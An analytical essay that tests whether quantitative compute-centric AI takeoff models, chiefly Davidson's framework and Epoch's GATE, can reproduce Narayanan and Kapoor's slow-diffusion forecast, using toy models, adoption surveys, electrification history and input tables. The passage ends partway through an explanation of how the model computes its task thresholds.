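# Reproducing the slow-diffusion forecast in quantitative models of AI takeoff

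## The normal-technology view and the models that forecast AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being able to do a modest part of human work to being able to do nearly all of it. Forecasters disagree about how long that period will last and how soon it will affect the rest of the economy. Some expect AI to change the economy over several decades, as electricity did, and they argue mostly from history and from how organisations behave. Others have built quantitative models, sets of equations that trace AI progress and economic growth year by year, in which the change tends to take between a few years and a decade or so. Anyone can change the numbers in these equations, so it is possible to enter the slow forecast's assumptions into the models and see what they produce. How much the result settles depends on what the two groups disagree about.

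### What the normal-technology view holds

The best-known statement of the slow view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, meaning general-purpose tools that transformed economies while people and institutions adapted and stayed in charge. The normal-technology view is that AI will follow the same path, with large effects that arrive over decades and remain under human control.

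In their argument about timing, they distinguish four activities that are often lumped together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use one of these, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, sometimes with changes to company structure, social norms and law. Each has its own speed limits. Invention can be very quick. Innovation is slower where mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed only hours of play against itself to surpass humans at chess, while self-driving cars, which improved through a similar loop of practice and data, took over two decades because safety limited how much each round of practice could grow.

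The forecast spans decades because diffusion is slow. The essay relies on the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification, in which the productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam with electric power until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan used the example again in a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), and argued that the corresponding stage for AI will also take decades and has not really started, even in software engineering, which adopted AI agents early.

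The normal-technology view does not require AI progress to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that people should not adopt their view because a new model disappoints, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. The original essay goes further and holds that the argument would survive however much progress in AI methods sped up. But the guide concedes that the thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives, meaning AI that builds its own better successors, and the 2026 keynote claims validity for the framework only until some such discontinuity. These statements are in some tension, because if the speed of invention makes no difference to the speed of impact, a process that only speeds up invention should make no difference either. The concession makes sense only if self-improving AI could also loosen the limits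 on how inventions turn into impact, a possibility the quantitative models can help examine.

The normal-technology view includes claims about how people should control AI and what governments should do about it, as well as claims about timing. A growth model could in principle reproduce only the slow-diffusion forecast, which is that capability may rise fast but use and economic effect follow slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor have not attached probabilities to this forecast, and they decline to sketch what 2035 or 2045 will look like, so anyone modeling it has to choose the numbers.

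### What the quantitative models do

The models are called "compute-centric" because they start from computing power. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. The median was about three years across 10,000 published simulations, with inputs drawn at random from ranges Davidson thought plausible. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, combines a similar account of computing with a full model of economic growth, in which a hypothetical planner decides how much to invest in AI. In its published results, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times the historical rate of about 3% a year during automation, and the gains arrive over roughly a decade.

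In both, spending buys hardware, which performs computing operations, while researchers find algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute is the number of computing operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use them. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. If a company doubles its budget, chips do twice as much per dollar and algorithms become twice as efficient, effective compute goes up eightfold. Davidson assumes that some very large amount of computing would have been enough to train AI for every cognitive task with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount.

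The models then use an idea from economics to convert effective compute into capability. They treat work as a long list of tasks, and a rule sets the fraction of those tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute, called the automatable share. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so the list includes the part of a plumber's job that involves making sense of what is under the sink.

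Automation in turn raises output in two ways. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can move to the other half and do twice as much of each, which doubles output. AI can also do far more of its half than people did, which raises output further, up to a limit set by the tasks that still need people. Davidson estimates a total gain of two- to eightfold in this case. Higher output leaves more money for computing, which restarts the chain. There is also a shorter loop, the AI research loop, in which AI automates some AI research and so speeds up its own improvement.

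A three-year takeoff and a forty-year diffusion contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Davidson defines takeoff by what AI *could* do. He treats the speed of AI's actual impact separately and expects it to be slower in general, with a possible rush at the end if AI far beyond human ability removes the obstacles to its own use. The two views do conflict over how quickly one AI advance contributes to the next, because Davidson's model assumes no lag between developing an AI system and putting it to work. They may also conflict over when takeoff starts. In Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their workflows and could make them within a year if they gave the job priority. A reader of the electrification story may doubt that many factories could have changed that quickly, whatever priority they gave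 it. On the normal-technology view, then, even the 20% threshold for the start of takeoff could be further off than the abilities of AI systems suggest.

### Inputs, variables and equations

An input to a model is a number the user sets. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the companion website to Davidson's report, has a playground where visitors enter inputs and watch the graphs change. A variable is a quantity the model calculates, such as output in a given year, and an equation relates inputs and variables. The variables and equations make up the model's structure, which stays the same whatever the user enters.

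A toy model makes this concrete. Let AI do none of the economy's tasks today, and let it take over a further *s* percentage points of them every year. After *t* years:

- share of tasks automated: *f* = *s* × *t*
- output, as a multiple of today's: *Y* = 1 / (1 − *f*)

The second equation is the lower limit in Davidson's formula, which counts only the gain from people moving to the remaining tasks. The input is *s*, while *f* and *Y* are variables. If *s* is 5 percentage points a year, AI does half of all tasks after ten years and output has doubled.

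If someone objects that this is too fast, the simplest response is to change an input. With *s* set to 2.5 and the equations unchanged, output after ten years is only a third higher than today.

In the slow-diffusion forecast, AI capability may well rise fast, but use lags behind it. The toy model can't represent this lag because *f* stands for both capability and use. Adding an equation separates the two. The variable *f* now stands only for the automatable share, the fraction of tasks AI is able to do, and a new variable, the deployed share, is the fraction of tasks people actually use AI for. The new equation sets the deployed share equal to the automatable share five years earlier, which gives an adoption delay of five years. Output now depends on the deployed share.

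| Toy model after ten years (worked calculation, not a published run) | AI able to do | AI used for | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 5 points a year | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Changed input: 2.5 points a year | 25% | 25% | 1.33 |
| Added equation: 5 points a year, five-year delay | 50% | 25% | 1.33 |

The last two rows give the same output, but only the one with the delay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Lowering *s* until growth is slow enough matches their forecast by assuming weak AI, which they do not assume. By year fifteen, however, the two versions differ, with the lower *s* giving 1.6 times today's output and the delay giving 2.0 times.

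Neither treatment works for objections to what a variable stands for. In the toy model, *f* is a fraction of a fixed list of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the original essay that once a machine can do a task, the task's value tends to fall and people turn to other work, some of which does not exist yet. On this view, the list of economically valuable tasks keeps changing, and the goal of AI that can do all of them keeps receding. If so, *f* may never reach 100%, and no setting of *s* can represent that.

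Davidson acknowledges that the economy has no literally fixed set of tasks, and a modeller could fairly answer this objection by adding an equation for the arrival of new ones. The objection would then be a reason to extend the model, so the line between an incomplete structure and a mistaken one is not sharp.

Narayanan raises a harder objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of World Bank conference slides with the same title as the essay. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, since deep learning would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. According to Narayanan, no one has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI that would explain this growth, and he suggests that "maybe jobs aren't mere bundles of tasks." If they aren't, AI's share of tasks is the wrong thing to measure,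 and a model could get that share right for radiologists in every year and still be wrong about the profession.

The radiology example is weaker than the suggestion it supports, though. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan offers another reason for the growth in radiology, which is that people want more of a task when it becomes faster and cheaper. A task model can easily include that explanation. Showing that the variable itself is at fault would require a job in which AI did every listed task well, demand had not grown, and employers still kept the people.

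### Why the kind of disagreement matters

Two people who disagree about an input can at least agree on what to measure, such as how much each tenfold increase in effective compute adds to what AI can do, or how long firms take to go from having access to an AI system to using it routinely. Measurement may still be hard. Davidson's range for the extra effective compute between partial and full automation, an important input, runs from about ten times to about a hundred million times. It is also not always obvious what to count. The original essay cites a study finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A modeller who measures adoption by the first figure will get a very different economy from one who uses the second. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the two camps have been growing more certain of their opposite readings as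 data comes in.

Choosing between rival model structures requires cases in which they predict different paths, such as electrification. A model in which output rises with each electrified machine predicts gains from the early years. In fact, gains were small for decades and became marked only after factories changed their layout, which favours a model with a separate, slow stage of reorganisation. This is decent evidence about factories, but whether it carries over to AI is debatable, because an AI system, unlike a dynamo, can perhaps help with the reorganisation.

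Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own view and the fast scenarios as different causal understandings of how technology affects society, and warn that a mixture of the two may be incoherent. But Narayanan also calls the framework "sort of a causal model", and people can write causal models as equations. Much of the result would then depend on whether the adoption delay stays constant as AI improves. Davidson thinks better AI may shorten it, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in the economy, gains in capability will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. A delay of a fixed number of years and a delay that shrinks with capability could fit today's data equally well but lead to very different outcomes over the coming decades.

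## Writing the slow-diffusion forecast as numbers

To compare a model run's dates and growth rates with a forecast of "slow" diffusion, a modeler first has to turn the forecast into targets, meaning values that a run either hits or misses. Most targets need some interpretation, but Narayanan and Kapoor say in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that they are describing what they see as the median outcome. The forecast should therefore be compared with the median run of a set of simulations. If only the slowest 5% of Davidson's 10,000 runs resembled the forecast, it would still be unlikely under his model.

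### The claims, stage by stage

In his World Bank slides, Narayanan pairs each stage between invention and economic change with a kind of measurement: benchmarks for new methods, uplift studies for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the slower adaptation of organisations. Uplift studies compare how well people do a job with and without a tool. The timing claims fit fairly well into the same groups.

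Narayanan and Kapoor write that impacts will be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". A model can represent this as an automatable share that rises quickly and has no early ceiling, though this is an interpretation, because they allow for rapid progress without predicting it. They also distrust the usual evidence of progress. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that dissects their argument, includes their example of GPT-4's reported score in the top 10% on the bar exam. The exam mostly rewards recall, so the score shows little about whether AI can practise law. A modeller who accepts this can't use benchmark scores directly as the automatable share, and needs evidence from work that someone would pay for.

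The product claims are harder to convert into numbers. AI researchers use the phrase "bitter lesson" for the observation that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI methods but say that in product development it "has never been even close to true". Their example is a social media site's recommender system, which still needs on the order of a million lines of other code around the AI. Their claim could be measured as the number of years between a laboratory demonstration and a dependable product, but they give no general figure, only cases such as self-driving cars. The critical reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the claim on the ground that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code. That is decent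 evidence that the product stage is getting shorter in software, though it has little bearing on products that need field trials. Davidson's model has no separate product stage, so it is simplest to count these years as part of the adoption delay.

The forecast is plainest about adoption: "Diffusion occurs over decades, not years." "Decades" means at least two, so the adoption delay should be at least 20 years. It is less clear which uses of AI this delay covers. Another much-quoted sentence, "AI diffusion lags decades behind innovation", refers to about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend. Most of these still run on decades-old statistical methods, partly for safety reasons. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which produced the fast scenario *AI 2027*, objects that these are the most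 conservative users and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. An economy-wide average has to include both groups, so a model shouldn't use either group's delay for the whole economy.

Growth needs the most interpretation, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect "transformative economic and societal impacts" to take decades but attach no growth rate to "transformative". Their one dated statement is that they expect 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They place their expectations about labour at the aggressive end of what economists expect, which is a reason not to attribute a sceptical growth estimate such as Daron Acemoglu's to them. A workable ceiling is 5% a year, above the historical 3% but below GATE's entire published range during automation.

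### Fast capability, slow effect

The most common mistake is to get a late date by delaying capable AI instead of slowing its adoption. A modeller can raise the AGI training requirement, the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task, until capable AI arrives only in 2050. Firms in the model then use it at once, and growth takes off in the 2050s. The date fits the forecast of "decades", but the run gets it by assuming weak AI, as the toy model did with a lower *s*.

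The reason for the delay affects what the model predicts when its inputs change. In the run with slow capability, doubling spending on computing brings the boom forward. If AI is already capable and firms are slow to use it, the same increase has little effect, and retraining workers or changing regulations does more. Narayanan's policy advice in the slides is to "promote diffusion, not innovation", which makes sense only in the second case.

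The target is therefore an early rise in the automatable share and a much later rise in the deployed share. A run can match both dates and still miss the forecast. Suppose the automatable share goes from 20% to 100% in three years, and people start using AI for each task exactly 25 years after it becomes automatable. The deployed share then also goes from 20% to 100% in three years. Impacts would come suddenly after a long period of little change, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to be "slow and gradual". So the targets need a third number, for how long the deployed share takes to rise once it starts.

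### Does the pair fit 2025 and 2026?

Capability has risen fast, including on paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Freelance projects come with a written brief and clear limits, which much office work lacks, so this score doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of all cognitive tasks. But because the index uses real paid projects, it avoids much of the bar exam complaint. Narayanan also said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly.

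Use has risen more slowly. According to US Census Bureau survey figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, and the share is rising gradually. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily.

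The evidence so far fits the pair, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than capabilities will. The support is weak, though, because most forecasters who expect a fast takeoff would also expect use to trail for a year or two after a jump in capability. The evidence would distinguish the two forecasts only if AI stays this capable and use is still rising slowly several years from now.

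### Counting users, hours and tasks

Some surveys suggest much faster adoption than these figures. International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index put adoption by organisations at 88% in 2025. That is more than three times the Census share, but an organisation can count as an adopter when one department tries a chatbot, and surveys cover different kinds of organisations.

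| What the survey counts | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that have adopted AI (Stanford) | 88% | 2025 |
| US businesses using AI (Census Bureau) | about 25% | reported December 2026 |
| US employees using AI at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 53% | third quarter of 2026 |
| US employees using AI daily (Gallup) | 16% | third quarter of 2026 |
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | August 2024 |

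The last row comes from the study that also found 40% of American adults using generative AI. That study is two years older than Gallup's figures, so growth explains part of the difference. But the 40% and 3.5% figures come from the same survey in the same month, so the gap between them reflects what each one counts. Someone who asks a chatbot one question counts as a user but adds only a few minutes to the hours.

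Users and hours also grow at different speeds. A user count includes each person only once, while hours keep rising as long as people find more to do with the tool. Suppose 40% of workers use AI for 5% of their time, which makes 2% of all hours. If 80% of workers later use it for 50% of their time, the total is 40% of all hours. Users have doubled while hours have risen twentyfold, so adoption started at half its later level when measured by users, but at a twentieth when measured by hours. User counts can also flatten early. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, apparently only 200 million a year later.

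The share of work hours that use AI is still not the same as the deployed share. The same study put the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours at both ends of the range. This assumes that an hour of work with AI produces 25% more than an hour without it. In the toy model, a deployed share of just under 0.9% produces a 0.875% gain in output. A modeller who instead entered 3.5%, the upper estimate for hours, would overstate the effect about fourfold.

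Gallup's figures allow a rough update, though it is not a published estimate. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily use it for one hour of an eight-hour day, AI is in use for 2% of work hours. If they use it for three hours, and another 37% of employees use it for an hour a week, the share is about 7% of work hours. At a 25% gain per hour of use, the deployed share is between 0.5% and 1.7%.

There are two good objections to relying on hours. The AI Futures Project points out that time spent is a poor guide to importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Davidson's method of weighting tasks by economic value addresses this in principle, but it requires data on which tasks people hand over to AI, which the surveys above don't record. The second, more recent objection is that an AI agent can work unattended for hours after a few minutes of instruction,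 and a survey of employees' time will miss nearly all of that work. The range for the deployed share in 2026 should therefore extend well above 1.7%, perhaps to 5%.

Even estimates of the number of users depend heavily on the survey question. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. The questions and samples probably differed, but a modeller who used the 76% figure would set the starting level of medical adoption about six times higher.

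### How long earlier technologies took

Electric motors are the main precedent for a delay of decades. According to Devine (1983), steam engines provided around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the twentieth century. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920, and by 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory, electric motors made up about 78% of capacity. Electricity took about 35 years from the first factory motor to become the main source of power. Its rise from at most a fifth of capacity to nearly four-fifths took about 30 years, and Devine describes this as perhaps the most rapid and complete of the shifts in energy use.

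The productivity gains came around the time most factories had switched to electric power. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date a marked acceleration in US manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War and trace it to the reorganisation of factories. An IMF article (2025) reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam were also slow, coming only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect overall productivity.

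Computers spread faster than factory motors. Personal computing took a couple of decades to pass 50% adoption in offices, and the internet spread faster still, according to the article *Machine dreams*. An adoption delay of 20 to 40 years covers both office computers and factory motors.

These delays are probably too long to use directly in a model. They are measured from a technology's first use, and when electricity was first used, motors were expensive and few places had a power supply. The adoption delay in a model starts only once AI can do the task. Some of the 45 years went into making electricity cheaper and more widely available, so a model that already includes improvements in AI would count that kind of progress twice if it used the full 45 years.

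A more basic objection is that AI doesn't need new equipment the way motors did, since factories had to install wiring and anyone with a phone can already open a chatbot. *AI is Not Normal Technology* instead compares AI to social media, search and smartphones, which took years to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new AI capabilities now reach users almost instantly, but they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people are still slow to change their workflows and institutions are slow to change their rules. Their example is American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

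AI may also help with that slow part. Firms had to reorganise jobs around earlier technologies, but *Lab vs. Life* includes the counter-argument that a flexible enough AI could adapt itself to the job. The AI Futures Project argues that this is already happening, since a lawyer can consult a language model much as they would a paralegal, often without the firm's approval.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of slow diffusion supports the objection better than it supports them. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A software update ended this delay, which came from users' habits, but updates won't end delays that come from medical licensing or liability law.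 The AI Futures Project also concedes that there are more barriers in industry, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories.

The objection is therefore strongest for desk work, where a delay of five or ten years seems quite possible, and especially for work inside AI companies, which can use their own latest models immediately. The average delay across the economy could be 20 years even if AI research had almost none. A run with an average delay of five years is also worth doing, but as a test of a rival forecast.

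### The targets

The growth target below covers only the first 20 years. In the toy model, if the deployed share rises from 1% to 20% over that time, AI adds about 1.1 percentage points a year to growth. On top of 3%, that makes about 4.1%, which is below the 5% ceiling. If the share then rises from 20% to 80% over 30 years, output from this source alone quadruples, which adds about 4.7 points a year and brings total growth to nearly 8%. So even if AI diffuses only as fast as electric motors did, growth eventually reaches unprecedented rates, provided that AI comes to do most of a fixed list of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject the fixed list, so the target leaves out the later period.

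The ranges are interpretations of the forecast, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not endorsed them. The first row uses "able" without Davidson's further condition that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

| Target for the middle run | Range | Basis | Interpretation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which AI is able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | 2026–2032 | Capability gains in 2025 and 2026; the forecast allows rapid progress | Some |
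| US deployed share in 2026 | 0.5–5% | Worked calculation from Gallup's figures, with an allowance for unattended agents | Some |
| Adoption delay for a typical task | 20–40 years | "Decades, not years"; office computers and factory motors | Little for the lower end, more for the upper |
| Time for the deployed share to rise from 20% to 80% | 20–30 years | "Slow and gradual"; factory motors took about 30 years | Much |
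| World economic growth in 2027 | 2.5–3.5% | 2027 "pretty much like" 2025 | Little |
| Average yearly growth in the 20 years after AI is able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | 3–5% | Historical rate at the lower end; below GATE's published range at the upper | Much |

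## Setting the inputs of Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's model projects AI capability, computing, research and world output year by year, so a user can compare a run with most of the slow-diffusion targets. The playground lets the user change the model's inputs, but none of them is an adoption delay. The user has to approximate slow diffusion with other inputs, mainly how hard AI is to train and how fast research and investment grow.

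### How a run works

At the core of the model are three equations that economists call production functions, which convert labour, machinery and other resources into output. In *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary on the model's website, one function covers goods and services, another covers research on computer hardware, and another covers research on software, meaning the algorithms for training AI. Each takes in capital (machines and equipment), human labour, effective compute, the share of tasks that AI does and a general level of productivity. The workforce and general productivity follow fixed paths. The model works out everything else in a repeating cycle:

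1. It calculates the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. It converts that amount into the share of tasks AI could do.
3. It divides capital, labour and effective compute among goods, hardware research and software research.
4. It calculates the output of each. More goods mean more money for chips, hardware research raises the number of operations per dollar, and software research makes algorithms more efficient.
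5. It starts again with the new totals.

All three functions have a form called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution", in which plenty of one task partly makes up for scarcity of another. A stripped-down version for goods, without capital, is:

- *Y* = [*f* × (*C* / *f*)^ρ + (1 − *f*) × (*H* / (1 − *f*))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is output, *f* is the share of tasks that AI does, *C* is the amount of AI work and *H* is the amount of human work. The substitution parameter, ρ, is −0.5 in Davidson's best guess. Suppose AI does half of all tasks and *H* is 1. If AI does only as much work on each of its tasks as people now do on each of theirs, *C* is also 1 and output is 2. If AI work grows without limit, the first term approaches zero, because ρ is negative, and output approaches 1 / (1 − *f*)^(1 − 1/ρ), which is 8. These results match the two- to eightfold gain that Davidson gives for automating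 half of all tasks. The range is about 1.25 to 2 for 20% of tasks and 4 to 64 for 75%.

The full model also includes some tasks that only machinery can do, not people or AI. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without more machinery would raise world output only about sixfold, but would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, computing power for experiments takes the place of machinery.

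### The central settings

The most important input is the AGI training requirement, which Davidson sets at 10^36 FLOP (1e36 in the playground). A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. This amount would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, if experts had had a few years to experiment with it. The estimate is based on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra's framework for estimating training needs from comparisons with living brains and trends in machine learning. Cotra's median for AI that would transform the economy was 10^35 FLOP, and Davidson multiplies it by ten because AGI is a harder goal. The largest training run at the time used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the requirement was over 300 billion times larger.

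The FLOP gap is 10^4 in the central setting, which means that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks needs 10^32 FLOP. The evidence for this number is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about 10^5. Human brain sizes suggest a smaller gap, because people with 10% bigger brains score about five IQ points higher on average. If that relationship held far beyond the human range, a gap of 10 to 100 would be enough. But brain comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale, while AI may be very good at some tasks long before it can do others.

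The model also has an investment threshold. Once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, companies and governments "wake up" to its value and spend much more on it. Workers earn about half of the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion, so 6% of their work is worth about $3 trillion a year. Crossing the threshold raises the annual growth of labour and equipment in hardware research from about 4% to 17%, and that of labour in software research from about 20% to 25%. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run also begins to triple every year until it reaches a cap, while worldwide spending on computing doubles about every three years. Davidson concedes that these are "hacky assumptions", since the model doesn't explain why investors would behave this way.

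### The three-year result

If human investment alone drives progress, effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first and later about 2.5-fold, so crossing a gap of 10^4 takes about eight years. Davidson's full model adds bottlenecks that lengthen this to about twelve years. When AI also does a growing share of research and production, takeoff shortens to five years, which is Davidson's central result.

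The median of the 10,000 simulations is lower still, at 2.9 years, for two reasons. Davidson redrew any set of inputs that implied AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or 5% of research tasks. Doing so removed many large gaps and cut the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. The simulations also allow for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work, in which case AI is already speeding up its own progress when takeoff begins.

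| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Published simulations | Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20th percentile | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Median | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80th percentile | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson used judgment to adjust the simulation results for factors the simulations omit. Sudden jumps in capability make very short takeoffs more likely, and delays in training and deploying AI make long ones more likely. After these adjustments, Davidson gave a takeoff of more than ten years a probability of about 20%.

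These estimates date from 2023, when Davidson described the probabilities as "massively in flux". The medians differ between published versions. The simulations in the report put full automation in 2043, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years. Davidson's later work focuses on automating AI research. Another forecaster has updated the takeoff model's inputs, using data in which effective compute grows about twelvefold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and assuming that AI in late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. With these inputs, the training requirement falls to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and full automation moves from 2040 to late 2028. The default settings therefore describe the present poorly, regardless of one's view on diffusion.

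### Inputs for a slower run

Davidson ranked the inputs by how much takeoff length changed when each was varied across its plausible range. The training requirement came first and the FLOP gap second. The table lists the changes that would slow a run. The sizes come from different exercises, so they aren't strictly comparable.

| Input | Central setting | To slow takeoff | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
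| AGI training requirement | 10^36 FLOP | Raise it | Median takeoff is 1.7 years with a median requirement of 10^31 and 2.9 years with 10^36 (published runs) |
| FLOP gap | 10^4 | Widen it | Each extra factor of ten adds about two years without AI automation and a little over one year with it (worked from the eight- and five-year results) |
| Loss from running research in parallel | Twice the effort counts as about 1.6 times | Increase it | Third in Davidson's ranking |
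| Returns to software research | Each doubling of total spending gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency | Lower them | Fourth in the ranking; the setting is already cautious |
| Head start of AI research in automation | Slightly easier to automate than other work | Remove it | Median takeoff rises from about three years to about four |
| Substitution parameter (ρ) | −0.5 | Make it more negative | At −1.25, the most that automating half of tasks can add falls from eightfold to about 3.5-fold (worked calculation) |
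| Swapping a larger training run for longer thinking | Optional | Forbid it | Full automation comes about five years later |
| Growth in chip spending after the threshold | 19% a year above economic growth of 3% | Lower it | Probably small: raising 19% to 40% shortened takeoff by about four months in the updated version |

A user who believes only the slow-diffusion forecast has little reason to change the first two rows in the direction shown. The forecast's target is for AI to be able to do 20% of cognitive tasks between 2026 and 2032. Davidson's best-guess run reaches full automation in 2044 after a five-year takeoff, so it passes 20% around 2039, too late for the target. Lowering the median requirement to 10^31 moves the median date of full automation to late 2033. The median takeoff is then 1.7 years, so AI passes 20% in about 2032, although subtracting one median from another gives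 only an approximate date. The setting that best fits the capability half of the forecast therefore shortens takeoff.

Davidson does, however, give a respectable argument for a wide gap in a post about a draft of the report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that were nowhere near able to automate the rest. AI could similarly automate 20% of today's tasks, and if that took many decades, it might feel like "progress as normal". This picture resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's. A user who accepts it has a good reason to widen the gap, because it is a claim about which tasks are hard for AI. It goes beyond the claim that people are slow to use AI.

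But widening the gap alone also makes full automation come sooner. If the requirement for full automation stays at 10^36, AI reaches 20% with less computing and so starts to help with research earlier. Davidson estimates that making takeoff two years longer brings full automation forward by three years, so takeoff must begin about five years earlier. To lengthen takeoff without bringing these dates forward, the user also has to raise the requirement.

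### Takeoffs longer than ten years

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years unless the training requirement is at least 10^38 FLOP. Once AI can do 20% of tasks, Davidson expects effective compute in the largest training run to grow more than fivefold a year, because such AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, which would attract investment, and would also do some of the research. Growth of exactly fivefold a year would multiply effective compute by about 10^7 over ten years, so a longer takeoff needs a FLOP gap above 10^7. In that case AGI has to be extremely hard to train, since AI able to do 20% of tasks was itself far beyond the systems of 2023.

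This rule of thumb has exceptions in published runs. The full-length version of Davidson's study, *Takeoff speeds report*, compares five scenarios with and without AI automation. In one, labelled "medium, conservative", takeoff lasts 27 years. That scenario appears to keep the central training requirement and set the other inputs for slow takeoff. Takeoff also lasts more than ten years in between 10% and 20% of the simulations. So a user can get a long takeoff without an enormous training requirement, but only by choosing slow values for many inputs at once, and each value needs its own justification.

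| Published scenario | Takeoff with AI automation | Takeoff without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 years | 16.5 years |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 years | 14.0 years |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 years | 63.6 years |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.4 years | 0.9 years |
| Medium, conservative | 27.0 years | 46.5 years |

Even a very high requirement may not be enough to reproduce the slow-diffusion forecast. In the playground version, a requirement of 10^39 and a gap of 10^7, with Davidson's best guesses for the other inputs, give a takeoff of about 8.6 years.

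### How a sceptical input brings investment forward

A published critique of the model traced a stranger consequence of that last pair of settings to the model's code. Suppose a user agrees with Davidson that AI will need 10^32 FLOP to do 20% of tasks, but thinks the hardest tasks will take a thousand times more computing than Davidson assumes. The user would naturally raise the requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 and the gap from 10^4 to 10^7. Dividing the requirement by the gap still gives the intended 10^32 FLOP for the 20% threshold.

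The model needs a threshold for every other share of tasks too, and it calculates them all from the same two inputs. With the requirement as *top*, the code sets:

- 50% of tasks: *top* / *gap*^(4/7)
- 20% of tasks: *top* / *gap*
- 10% of tasks: *top* / *gap*^(8.5/7)
- 5% of tasks: *top* / *gap*^(9.5/7)

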